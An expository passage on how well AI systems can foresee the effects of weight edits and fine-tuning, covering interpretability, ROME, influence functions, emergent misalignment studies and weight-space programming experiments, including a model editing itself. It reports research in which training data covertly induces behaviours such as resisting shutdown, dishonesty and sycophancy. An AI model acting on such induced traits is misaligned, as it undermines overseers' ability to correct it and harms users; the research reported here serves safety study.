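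### Unlabelled parameters and superhuman readers

Some researchers doubt that compression would help much even if it worked. Nobody could make sense of a trillion unlabelled weights, or of an explanation that replaced them with a billion unlabelled parameters. Converting an image classifier with 100 million weights into 5 million lines of code with a million meaningless variable names would make it only a little easier to study. On this view, the visual world is complicated, so any program that recognises most of what is in it must be complicated too.

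This argument is right that size is not the main problem, but a good explanation also includes labels. In Olah's example from an image network, the weights between two unknown neurons look like arbitrary numbers. Once researchers know that one neuron detects windows, another wheels and a third cars, the same weights show that the network recognises a car by windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Bushnaq and colleagues automatically labelled the pieces of their language model, but some of the labels were inaccurate.

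A superintelligent system could also use an explanation far too long for people to read. At one entry per second, a person would need almost 32 years without a break to read a billion labelled entries. If each entry took 100 tokens, the trillion-weight network from the earlier estimates could read them all with 2×10^23 operations, about one six-hundredth of the operations used to train it. The system would also have to work out how the entries interact. A billion entries form about 5×10^17 pairs, so this would be feasible only if the entries in most pairs barely interacted.

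Another obstacle, discussed by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, is that networks may use "alien concepts" that no human could understand, however good the explanation. They call the opposite view explanatory optimism and present it as an unproved conjecture. A system with a better memory and more time to study than a human would probably understand more of these concepts. But it would not automatically understand the concepts in its own network, just as people who recognise faces easily usually cannot explain how they do it.

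### What mature interpretability would have to deliver

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. For a system that edits itself, we can call interpretability mature if it provides:

- an account of the whole network, with a reliable estimate of how much it leaves out
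- predictions for unfamiliar inputs that take less computation than running the network
- explanations of separate parts that remain correct when one combines them
- predictions of what will happen if a part changes, before anyone changes it
- an updated account after each edit, at a small fraction of the cost of training

The explanation of the addition network comes close to this standard, but producing it took a lot of manual work. The explanations of language models fall well short. Even in the decomposition of a four-layer model, the needed pieces alone predict text only about as well as the model did after a tenth of its training.

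Olah compares understanding a network's weights to reverse-engineering the core of the Linux operating system, and thinks it may be extremely hard but not impossible. He suggests starting with small parts and gradually extending what researchers understand. In one image network, researchers understood the curve-detecting neurons well enough to write a replacement circuit from scratch. The Linux comparison may be too favourable in one respect, because programmers divided Linux into parts that other people could maintain, and nobody did this for a neural network.

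Recent reviews mostly describe the obstacles as unsolved problems. Sharkey and colleagues think the theory behind current methods is weak, and that networks' lack of natural parts is a reason to look for better ways to divide them up. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see a more fundamental limit. They argue that no general algorithm can find the best explanation of every network for every purpose, because the search always depends on assumptions about the network and on what the explanation is for.

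Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list several of the field's open problems, including incompleteness, scaling to larger models, robustness to deliberate attack, and whether an interpretation describes something that is really in the network. They also identify the risk of false confidence from a partial or incorrect understanding. A system that mistook a partial account of itself for a complete one might make a harmful edit because the account did not show the harm.

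## Calculating what a weight edit will do before making it

A system without a full explanation of its network may still be able to calculate what a particular edit will do. The most general method comes from calculus and requires only the weights and an input, with no knowledge of features or circuits.

### Approximating a small edit

Let f(x; θ) be one number that the network outputs for input x, such as the score of one token. θ stands for the whole list of weights, and Δ for the list of changes that an edit makes to them. For small changes,

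f(x; θ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ) + JΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

- f(x; θ) is the output before the edit.
- J, the gradient, has one number for each weight, which is how fast the output rises as that weight increases. JΔ multiplies each weight's change by its number and adds up the results.
- H, the Hessian, is a table with one number for each pair of weights, which is how much changing one weight alters the effect of changing the other. ΔᵀHΔ multiplies each entry by the changes to both weights and adds up the results.

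In the six-weight loan network, an applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 30 has a score of 20. Suppose an edit raises two weights from 1 to 1.1: the one that multiplies income in neuron 1, and the one leading out of neuron 1. Taken separately, the change to the income weight adds 50 × 0.1 = 5 to the score and the change to the outgoing weight adds 20 × 0.1 = 2, so JΔ is 7. Each change also increases the other's effect. The entry for this pair of weights is 50 and appears twice in H, so ½ΔᵀHΔ is ½ × 2 × 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5. The predicted score is therefore 20 + 7 + 0.5 = 27.5. This is exact, because neuron 1 now has the value 55 − 30 = 25, and 1.1 × 25 = 27.5.

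The prediction is exact because only two edited weights multiply each other. In a network with many layers, the output depends on products of many weights, so the prediction is only approximate and gets worse as the edit gets larger. H also has an entry for each pair of weights, which means 10^24 entries for a trillion weights, too many to store. However, a program can calculate ΔᵀHΔ for a particular edit with a few passes through the network, without storing H.

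### Neurons that switch on or off

The approximation can fail badly even for a single neuron. Suppose a network has one adjustable weight, w = 1.5, and the output y = 2·ReLU(wx − 1). When the neuron is on, the gradient is 2x, so raising w by 0.1 raises y by 0.2x. When it is off, the gradient is zero.

| Input x | Change to w | Output before | Predicted output | True output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
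| 1 | −0.3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | −0.8 | 1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | +1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Lowering w by 0.8 switches the neuron off at x = 1, and the gradient contains no information about where this happens. Neither does H, which is zero because the output is a straight line on either side of the switch.

The last two rows describe the same edit at different inputs. Someone who wanted to triple the output at x = 1 could raise w by 1, and the gradient would predict the result exactly. At x = 0.5, the edit also switches the neuron on and moves the output from 0 to 0.5. The gradient misses this side effect because the neuron is off before the edit, which makes the gradient zero.

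Many language models use a smooth curve instead of a ReLU, so H is not zero, but a neuron far below its threshold still has a gradient close to zero. Gradient descent handles this by taking small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one. But it calculates gradients only on the training examples, so a step can switch on neurons for other inputs without the gradients showing it.

### An edit whose side effects have a formula

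For some edits, one can calculate the effect on a single layer exactly, however large the edit is. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) presents such an edit for changing one fact at a time, for example to make a language model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" begins with a search for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, retrieves facts about a subject. Across 1,000 factual statements, adding noise to the subject's name lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. The researchers then restored the original activations at one place at a time. Restoring them after layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the neurons in the middle layers.

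In each of these layers, the neurons' activations form a list of numbers k, and a grid of weights W turns this list into an output Wk. Meng and colleagues treat k as a key, which identifies the subject, and Wk as a value, which contains what the model has learned about it. To change a fact, they need a new grid Ŵ that turns the subject's key k* into a chosen value v*. Many grids would do this. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), picks the one that disturbs other keys least:

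1. Collect the keys from many ordinary texts as the columns of a table K, with the values they should produce in a table V. Assume that training has already made W the best fit, so that it minimises the total squared error of WK − V. Calculus then gives WKKᵀ = VKᵀ.
2. The new grid must minimise the same error while also satisfying Ŵk* = v*. The standard method for such conditions, Lagrange multipliers, gives ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ, where Λ is a list of numbers still to be found.
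3. Write C for KKᵀ and subtract the equation in step 1 from the one in step 2. This leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, so Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ.
4. The condition Ŵk* = v* then determines Λ, which is (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

From this we can work out what the edit does to any other key k:

Ŵk − Wk = (v* − Wk*) × s(k), where s(k) = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Every input to the layer therefore gets the same change in output as the target, multiplied by a single number s(k). For the target, s is 1, and for an input with s = 0.1, the output moves a tenth as far in the same direction.

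Suppose the layer has only two neurons and the subject's key is (1, 1). Ordinary texts activate the first neuron more strongly, so C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula gives s = 0.1 for the key (1, 0) and s = 0.9 for the key (0, 1). ROME puts most of the edit on the neuron that other texts use less, which keeps the total disturbance small. But any input that relies on that neuron changes almost as much as the target.

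The formula covers only the edited layer. A shift of 0.1 in the value for another building might also make the model place that building in Paris. Finding out requires running all the later layers, where attention carries the shift to other tokens and neurons may switch on or off. Meng and colleagues also had no formula for v* and found it by gradient descent, running the model repeatedly until some value made "Paris" likely without changing how the model completed "Space Needle is a". They estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia, so the edit protects keys that are common in similar text.

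They measured the remaining side effects on nearby facts. After editing the model to place one Paris landmark in another city, for example, they would check whether it still placed the Louvre in Paris. The table shows how often the model ranked the true answer above the false one the edit had introduced. GPT-J has 6 billion weights. The last column is for ordinary gradient descent on one layer.

| Model | Before the edit | After ROME | After gradient descent |
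|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 78.1% | 75.4% | 40.4% |
| GPT-J | 83.0% | 78.9% | 10.3% |

On an older test, which checked a random unrelated fact instead of a nearby one, gradient descent looked almost harmless, lowering GPT-2 XL's accuracy only from 24.2 to 23.2 per cent. Fifteen volunteers judged text from ROME-edited models somewhat less fluent than text from models edited by a more cautious form of gradient descent, a difference the automatic fluency score did not show.

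The effect of an edit to a network's last layer is easier to calculate because no later layers transform it. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (Ropinski and Kranz, 2026) describes such an edit for image classifiers. The last layer calculates a score for each class from a list f(x) of features of the image x. The edit adds β times a list d to the weights for the desired class and subtracts it from those for the old one. For every image, the desired class's score then rises by exactly β(d·f(x)), the old class's score falls by the same amount, and no other score changes. Anyone who has stored f(x) for a million images can therefore calculate the effect on all of them without running the network again.

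### Predicting the effect of training examples

A system can also change its weights by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network further on a smaller set of examples. The system then chooses the examples rather than the weight changes, so it needs to predict what training on those examples will do.

Influence functions estimate how a network would behave if one example had been missing from its training. The influence of training example z on the error for a test input z′ is

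∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the error on one example, ∇L is its gradient, and H is the Hessian of the average training error. ∇L(z) describes how the example z pulled on the weights. H⁻¹ converts this pull into how far the weights would move if z counted for slightly less, and ∇L(z′) converts that movement into a change in the error on z′.

Suppose a model has a single weight w, the error on each example z is ½(w − z)², and the training examples are 1, 2, 3 and 6. Training sets w to their average, which is 3. The gradient for the last example is 3 − 6 = −3, H is 1, and each example makes up a quarter of the data, so the formula predicts that removing the 6 would shift w by −0.75, to 2.25. The true answer is 2. The formula is exact only for a tiny reduction in how much an example counts, and removing the example completely is a much larger change.

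The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error, which is rarely the case for large networks, and calculating H⁻¹ is impossible at their size, so researchers use approximations. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three of these in *Under the Influence* by training pairs of language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. One model in each pair saw all the text, and the other saw the same text with every sentence that had a certain property, such as a grammatical construction, removed. When only the first model learned the construction, the removed sentences must have been responsible, so a good influence function should rank them near the top.

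For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-ranked training sentences had the right property. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30 per cent, while a simple keyword search found only correct sentences. For facts about the world, the best result was 35 per cent. Many of the other high-ranked sentences were relevant, since "the boy hurt his knee" may also help a model learn to use "himself".

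Finding the sentences that influence a behaviour is easier than predicting how much they will change it. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) checked influence scores by training 270 small models with different groups of sentences removed, but cautions that this does not show the scores predict how much the behaviour will change. The method can also miss redundancy, where removing one sentence has no effect because others teach the same thing.

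A more accurate method differentiates through the whole training run. It gives each training example a weight of 1 and calculates how the finished model's output would respond to a slight change in each weight. Adding up these responses for a group of examples gives a prediction of the effect of removing them. *MAGIC* (2025) reports nearly perfect predictions for a specific model when the random choices in training stay the same. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), one such calculation covers every possible subset of the examples and takes about as much compute as the training itself. But it covers only one output and requires going through the training once, so a system could use it to choose which examples to leave out of the next run but not the first.

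### Forecasts from activation directions

Other methods try to forecast the result of fine-tuning without doing any. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that represents a character trait, such as flattery or malice. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), one computes it by averaging the model's activations over responses that show the trait and subtracting the average over responses that do not. Adding the vector to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

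To screen a training example, researchers measure how far the activations it produces differ from the model's usual ones along this direction. A large difference suggests that training on the example would push the model towards the trait. According to *Concept Influence* (2026), a team led by Runjin Chen showed in 2025 that this method can identify the fine-tuning data that will give a model a certain persona. The method probably works because fine-tuning can have almost the same effect as adding a constant vector to the activations, as *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out.

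Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, made forecasts without choosing a trait in advance. They averaged the model's activations over all the training examples, added a multiple of this average to the activations of the unmodified model, and asked it test questions such as what its favourite animal was. The datasets taught these preferences without mentioning them. The table gives the share of Qwen3-14B's answers that named each favourite.

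| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecast for pandas took 449 seconds of computing, compared with 2,519 for the fine-tuning. The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The Reagan forecast was in the right direction but far too low, and the New York forecast was in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues tried multiples from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, so a forecast made before anyone knew the answer would probably be less accurate.

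Steering a model towards one behaviour by adding a vector to its activations can also change other behaviours. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured these side effects among 67 behaviours in three models. They were common and often one-way, so that strengthening one behaviour changed a second but not the reverse. The similarity between two behaviours did not explain this. However, the unsteered model's activations predicted much better than simple baselines whether a behaviour would increase or decrease. Such forecasts could also apply to some weight edits, because adding the same vector to a layer's activations on every input is equivalent to changing the layer's bias weights.

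### Emergent misalignment

The best-known failure to foresee the effects of fine-tuning was discovered by accident. According to *Where is the Mind?*, Jan Betley was fine-tuning a model to write insecure code for an unrelated experiment when he asked it about its alignment, meaning whether its aims matched those its developers intended. The narrow training had made the model misaligned on questions unrelated to code. In 2025, he and his colleagues described this as emergent misalignment.

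Later work partly explains this. It may be easier for training to shift the model towards a malicious character that it already represents, and that would write such code, than to change only how the model writes code. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) used sparse dictionaries on four models and found that the fine-tuning strengthens a small number of character features. Directly strengthening single features also increased misalignment, and weakening them reduced it. These features respond to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on AI-written questions and answers with the same content did, so a forecast based only on the topic of the data would have been wrong.

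Studies disagree about how often the effect occurs. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early mostly avoided the problem and kept over 90 per cent of task performance. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by contrast, all four models became misaligned on each of three datasets. Differences in measurement may explain some of the disagreement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) notes that the usual misalignment rates depend on a few test questions, the choice of judge and the thresholds. It tested 8 models on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

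The outcome of fine-tuning is partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) showed in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning can be used to predict how aligned its answers to them will be afterwards. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a larger test in *Alignment Forecasting*, with 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a certain model on a certain dataset will noticeably increase a certain failure. A forecaster's score is how often it gives a higher forecast to a case where the failure increased than to one where it did not, so guessing scores 0.5.

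Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when Chen and colleagues simply showed them sample data and asked. Models that forecast their own fine-tuning scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. This is weak evidence about self-knowledge, because these models were also less capable than the other forecasters. The best method scored 0.801. It combined four numbers in a simple statistical formula:

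- how often this failure had increased in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how consistently the data encourages this failure, in the judgment of an AI system that searches the dataset
- the highest such rating for any of the failures
- how often the model already fails in this way

This method does not examine the model's weights, and it gives a probability without an explanation. Chen and colleagues tested it only on datasets of about 1,000 examples and measured failures with multiple-choice questions.

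In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to produce small datasets that seem designed to defeat such forecasts. Each of the 6,575 datasets increases one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, while looking as ordinary as possible. One consists of everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. Ye and colleagues also cite an accidental case, in which business-skills data made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, and this was discovered only after the model's release.

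They asked 21 machine-learning researchers to guess the side effects of 64 of these datasets. In 63 per cent of trials, the researchers named a behaviour that the data did cause. Guessing at random would have achieved 50 per cent, because many datasets cause several of the eight behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 86 per cent, but this overstates how well it predicts side effects. In 57 per cent of trials it identified the behaviour that the search had aimed for, and most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets happened to cause. The model was still clearly better than the researchers, who identified the behaviour the search had aimed for in 21 per cent of trials, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing.

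### Edits on top of edits

A system that improves itself repeatedly must also predict how its edits will combine. If it makes edits Δ₁ and Δ₂, the gradient term adds their effects, but the Hessian term contains an extra part, Δ₁ᵀHΔ₂, that appears only when both edits are made. A thousand edits produce 499,500 of these extra terms, one for each pair.

Two edits that are harmless separately can be harmful together. In the network y = 2·ReLU(wx − 1) with w = 1.5, raising w by 0.4 leaves the output at x = 0.5 unchanged at 0. A system that tested the edit on this input would find it safe. If it then made the same edit again, w would be 2.3 and the output would rise to 0.3.

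With ROME, a later edit also disturbs earlier edits in the same layer, and the formula for s(k) gives the amount. Suppose each of a thousand later edits moves the value of the first edited fact by 1 per cent of the distance the first edit moved it. If the directions are unrelated, the disturbances partly cancel and add up to about 32 per cent of that distance, since the square root of 1,000 is about 32. If they all point the same way, they add up to ten times that distance. The system could calculate these sums for that layer, but it would still have to run the later layers to learn whether the first edit still worked.

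Ordinary training has a similar problem, since learning new tasks one after another tends to overwrite old skills. *WeightCode* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies such as keeping the weights close to their old values, training on stored examples of the old tasks, and storing edits in a separate table attached to a layer.

They also tested a second round of direct edits, in which a language model wrote the programs that made the changes. The first round had made an image classifier more robust to noise. Six programs for the second round made it 5 to 15 percentage points more accurate on low-contrast images and preserved the earlier gain. The language model had access to the first program's code, and each test of a new edit also measured robustness to noise. Edits can therefore accumulate when someone keeps testing the earlier ones, but two rounds are too few to predict much about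 what would happen after hundreds.

Li and colleagues also copied the weight changes from one network to others that had the same layout but were trained separately, and this had almost no benefit. When they instead ran the same program on each new network to calculate changes from that network's own weights, they kept 83 to 110 per cent of the gain on average. A system that has changed a lot since it planned an edit may likewise have to recalculate it.

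### When calculating is better than testing

A system can always find side effects by making the edit on a copy and running the copy on M inputs. This shows the true result for those inputs, if the system measures the right thing. *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an edit that substantially raised a model's score on differential equations. The score compared the text of the answers with reference solutions. A separate check showed that the model was writing its formulas more like the references but wasn't solving more equations. In *Weight-Space Programming Changes How an LLM Uses Python for Computational Biology* (Sato, 2026), edited models gave the correct final answer to one problem in 18 of 100 trials, compared with none before the edit, but their Python code produced the correct result in only 22 trials, down from 60.

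A calculation that requires at least as much computation as these M runs, and covers only the same M inputs, has no advantage over testing. The gradient has no advantage for a single edit, because calculating it takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass and the prediction is only approximate. But the system can reuse the gradient for other small edits on the same inputs. Testing a thousand of them takes a thousand forward passes per input, while using the gradient takes the equivalent of about three, plus one multiplication for each weight that an edit changes. The system could then test only the most promising edits.

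By the same comparison, calculating the effects of edits to the last layer saves a lot of work, because the system runs the network once per image and can then calculate the exact effect of any number of edits. With ROME, the system can reuse the activations from before the edited layer, but it must run all the later layers again. If it edits layer 18 of GPT-2 XL's 48, this saves a little over a third of the work. The forecasts by Wang and colleagues took about 10 to 27 per cent of the time needed for fine-tuning, but their errors could be as large as the one for New York.

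A calculation can also be worth doing, however much computing it takes, if it covers inputs that nobody has run. The formula for the one-neuron network does this. Raising w from 1.5 to 2.5 doesn't change the output for any x up to 0.4. It switches the neuron on for x between 0.4 and two thirds, and raises the output by exactly 2x above two thirds. These three statements cover infinitely many inputs, including x = 0.5, where the edit has a side effect that a system testing only whole numbers would miss.

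## Experiments in which AI models read and edit network weights

In November 2026, several research teams gave language models the weights of a neural network and asked them to explain or improve it without gradient descent, a task researchers call weight-space programming. This work bears directly on whether an AI system can know what an edit will do. The tools each study allowed matter as much as the scores, because a language model that can run the network may find a successful edit by trial and error, which is impossible with the weights alone.

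### Naming a network's task from its weights

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term with experiments on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In one experiment, GPT-6 received the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network, without its code or any way to run it. It answered with 99 per cent confidence that the network played Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball with a paddle. From other weight files, it named the shape that an image generator drew and the language that a tiny transformer had learned.

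Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that the game was easier to recognise than it sounds. The game is played on a 10-by-10 grid, and the prompt labelled the five kinds of information that the network receives about each cell, such as "agent" and "moving objects". The network's first layer has 32 neurons, so 16,000 weights each connect a labelled input from a known cell to a neuron. For each kind of information, combining the sizes of the weights from each cell gives a map of where on the grid the network gives that information the most weight. For Breakout, the "agent" map shows a horizontal line at the bottom, where the paddle moves. Goedecke produced these maps with three lines of code and thinks most of the games are obvious from them. He thinks GPT-6 did impressive mental arithmetic by recognising the game without code, but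 not superhuman AI research.

The ability is also not limited to the strongest models, since Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, got a much smaller model to do one of the reading tasks. Some of the evidence is thin. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, credits Takehi and colleagues with releasing complete logs, but points out that some of their eight experiments rest on three or four correct answers to toy problems, while others cover thousands of trials. A model that reads weights correctly only 60 per cent of the time would still get four out of four about one time in eight.

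GPT-6 could not identify from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning inclined to flatter its users. It succeeded when it could also inspect their attention patterns, which exist only while a network runs. This test is the more relevant one for whether a system could learn its own character.

### Calculation and memory in weight reading

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Nazmus Sakib Ahmed tested whether a model could read weights without the helpful labels. Ahmed trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights on five collections of pictures and gave every weight to Claude Opus 5.5 as text. Claude had no tools and was not given the names of the collections or their classes.

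Claude did well at local calculations. Ahmed had stopped training one network after three steps, and Claude correctly inferred from the averages stored in it that training had lasted about three steps. In the last layer of other networks, trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of small photographs in ten classes, Claude found a pattern that separates outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 (the vehicles) from the other six (the animals).

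But Claude seems to have taken the meaning of the outputs from memory. Ahmed renumbered the outputs of one network so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude found the new groups but still assumed the standard order of classes, so it misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted. Ahmed then shuffled the weights within each part of the network, which reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, with 45 per cent confidence, presumably because of the size of the input and the number of outputs. It also named CIFAR-10 for three networks trained on pictures of fast food. A network that classified satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy looked to Claude like a classifier of animal photographs.

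Most of these results come from single runs with one model, and they do not show that GPT-6 makes the same mistakes. They do suggest a general problem for a system reading its own weights. The system could legitimately use what it knows about its training data and layout, but it cannot work out from this knowledge what a new edit does, because the edit makes the network differ from anything it remembers.

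Language models trained to read weights can follow a network's computation more closely. In the Weight Oracles study, Kabra and colleagues fine-tuned models to simulate small transformers from their raw weights, with up to 99 per cent accuracy on new examples. The transformers had only about 2,000 weights, and ordinary code combined the steps and did the operations that involve no weights. This method still predicts a network's output by working through its computation, and it is slower than running the network directly.

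According to Ahmed, another trained method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, trains adapters (small sets of extra weights) to describe how fine-tuning has changed a model's weights, instead of describing the whole network. This is closer to what a self-editing system needs, because the change exists as a list of numbers before anyone uses the edited model. But a method trained on fine-tuning may misdescribe a direct edit that looks quite different.

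### Repairing a language model

For their best-known result, Takehi and colleagues asked GPT-6 to edit the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 0.8 billion weights, to make it better at mathematics. GPT-6 could analyse the weights with Python and run the small model on practice questions a limited number of times, but it could not use gradients. By changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the total, it raised the model's score on the MATH-500 test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. The model's score on a test of following instructions tripled.

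Willison reports that Matthew Honnibal, who wrote the software library spaCy, called the study misleading because it conflates reading weights without tools and editing them with code. Without tools, GPT-6 cannot have named a game by running the network, but its success in editing Qwen with code could have come partly from trial and error.

Qwen3.5-0.8B has an unusual tendency to repeat itself while reasoning and never reach an answer. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-WSP* that it fails to finish within 32,000 tokens on about 90 per cent of questions. A score of 7.9 per cent therefore means that most of the answers it does reach are correct. The edit mainly stopped the repetition, letting the model use an ability it already had. GPT-6 could not improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself.

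Goedecke describes how GPT-6 found the edit:

1. It wrote four pairs of texts, one with repetition and one without in each pair.
2. It measured which weights contributed to the difference between the activations on the two kinds of text.
3. It weakened those weights and tested whether the repetition stopped.

He argues that a competent human researcher would have done the same, since people already use this method to remove other behaviours from models. He expects AI to help AI research mainly by improving training, just as programmers change source code instead of editing compiled programs. A correct idea of the cause matters more for foresight than a new method. GPT-6 correctly identified one direction in the activations as the cause of the repetition and used this to calculate the edit, but it still needed test runs to find a version that worked.

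### Three searches with different results

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, repeated this kind of experiment 16 times. GPT-6 edited Qwen3.5-0.8B or the larger Qwen3.5-9B, with one of seven tests as its target. In each search, it could run up to 300 Python analyses of the weights and make 50 requests to run the model, again without gradients. Three of the searches had the same task, to improve the smaller model at mathematics:

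| Search | Weights changed | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,023 | 29.45 points |
| Second | 1,037,572 | 5.00 points |
| Third | 1,981,083 | 27.30 points |

All three edits changed the same grid of weights in layer 23. An editor that could calculate the effects of its edits would probably not have settled for a 5-point gain when a much smaller change to the same grid produced a 29-point gain. GPT-6's results depended on which edits it happened to try.

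Development scores were also a poor guide to performance on new questions. In the 14 searches for which Hu and colleagues give both figures, the best development gain averaged 20.4 points, but the gain on held-out questions, which GPT-6 had never used, averaged 6.7. In one case, a candidate edit to the 9B model gained 29.69 points on mathematics in development but lost 0.35 points on the held-out test. The unedited model already solved 97.70 per cent of the held-out questions, so there was little left to gain. Choosing the best of many noisy scores also favours edits that scored well by chance.

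In a search for edits that would raise the 9B model's score on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, GPT-6 found one that first gained 6.25 points but did slightly worse than the original when GPT-6 checked it on other questions. GPT-6 discarded the edit and kept the original weights, as it did in 6 of the 16 searches. This caution is useful, but it came from further testing.

Some edits raised scores on other tasks more than the edits designed for those tasks did. The first mathematics edit raised the small model's score on SciBench, a set of university science problems, by 20.10 points, while the edit GPT-6 had designed for SciBench raised it by 17.11. The same repetition problem probably affected both tests. Other edits made the model slightly worse at tasks they weren't designed for.

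An edit can be more predictable when its target activations are known in advance. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, studied edits that replace the examples people often put in a prompt to show a model what to do. In most runs, the editors measured how the examples shifted the activations at the end of the prompt, then wrote this shift into the weights. Without examples, the edited models usually did as well as the original did with them, and as well as models fine-tuned on the same examples. Like the ROME formula, this approach starts from a target value at one place in the network. However, the edited models did worse when the prompt's wording changed, probably because the sparsest edits used neurons that are almost inactive except with a particular prompt format.

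### Telling an impossible edit from a hard one

*WeightBench* separately tests abilities that single demonstrations combine. Its 42 tasks use networks of 2,000 to 7 billion weights. In the reading tasks, agents can analyse the weights with code but cannot run the network, and monitoring software checks for attempts to do so. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. An edit scores lower if it makes the network worse at other things.

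| Task | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.671 | 0.656 | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Repairing networks | 0.300 | 0.381 | 0.404 | 0.571 |
| Telling infeasible edits from hard ones | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.492 | 0.260 |
| Writing networks from nothing | 0.369 | 0.569 | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Compressing networks without data | 0.177 | 0.225 | 0.207 | 0.220 |

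The experiment in the third row comes closest to measuring foresight. A small edit can stop a model from repeating itself, which lets it use mathematics it already knows, but it cannot add complicated knowledge the model never learned. Agents had to refuse impossible requests and attempt difficult but possible ones. The three Claude models did about as well as random guessing and GPT-6.1-sol did worse, so none of them could reliably tell from the weights whether a skill was blocked or missing.

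By contrast, the two best models were good at writing the weights of working game-playing networks that they had never run. Takehi and colleagues had reported the same of GPT-6, whose networks beat ones trained for 100 million steps. This took foresight, since the models could not search for weights that worked. But it is easier than predicting the effects of editing a trained network, because a model that writes a network decides what each neuron is for, while one that edits a trained network must first find out. Goedecke adds that people can also turn a simple program into a network by hand.

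All these scores are lower bounds, because any run the monitoring software flags counts as zero until a person reviews it, and nobody had yet reviewed the flagged runs. GPT-6.1-sol also attempted only 9 of the 13 repair tasks. The low scores for repair and compression do not all reflect poor understanding. For half of the 42 tasks, the reference solution used access the agents did not have, such as gradients, so it is unclear whether anyone could solve those tasks from the weights alone.

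### A small model that edits itself

In the experiments so far, one model edited another. Ling and colleagues let Qwen3.5-0.8B edit itself, in a loop:

1. The model sees a list of the 318 groups of weights it may change and picks one or two.
2. It receives statistics about them, such as the average, and up to 64 of the actual values.
3. It proposes an edit, such as multiplying a block of weights by some number, and gives a reason.
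4. A separate program tests the edit on practice questions and keeps it if the score rises.
5. The edited model proposes the next edit.

The model could not analyse its weights with code, and the program in step 4 did all the testing. The best run that started from the original weights raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 11.8 to 61.0 per cent. Another model reached 59.9 per cent with changes to only 32 numbers.

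The model's reasons for its edits were often nonsense. Before making the edit that led to the score of 61.0 per cent, it had read that one group of weights had an average of −1.979. According to its explanation, somebody had mistakenly multiplied another group by this number, and the edit would undo the error. But the edit multiplied by −1.979 instead of dividing by it. The stated reason for another successful edit was "The cost of one chair is $11", which the model had copied from an answer to a practice question.

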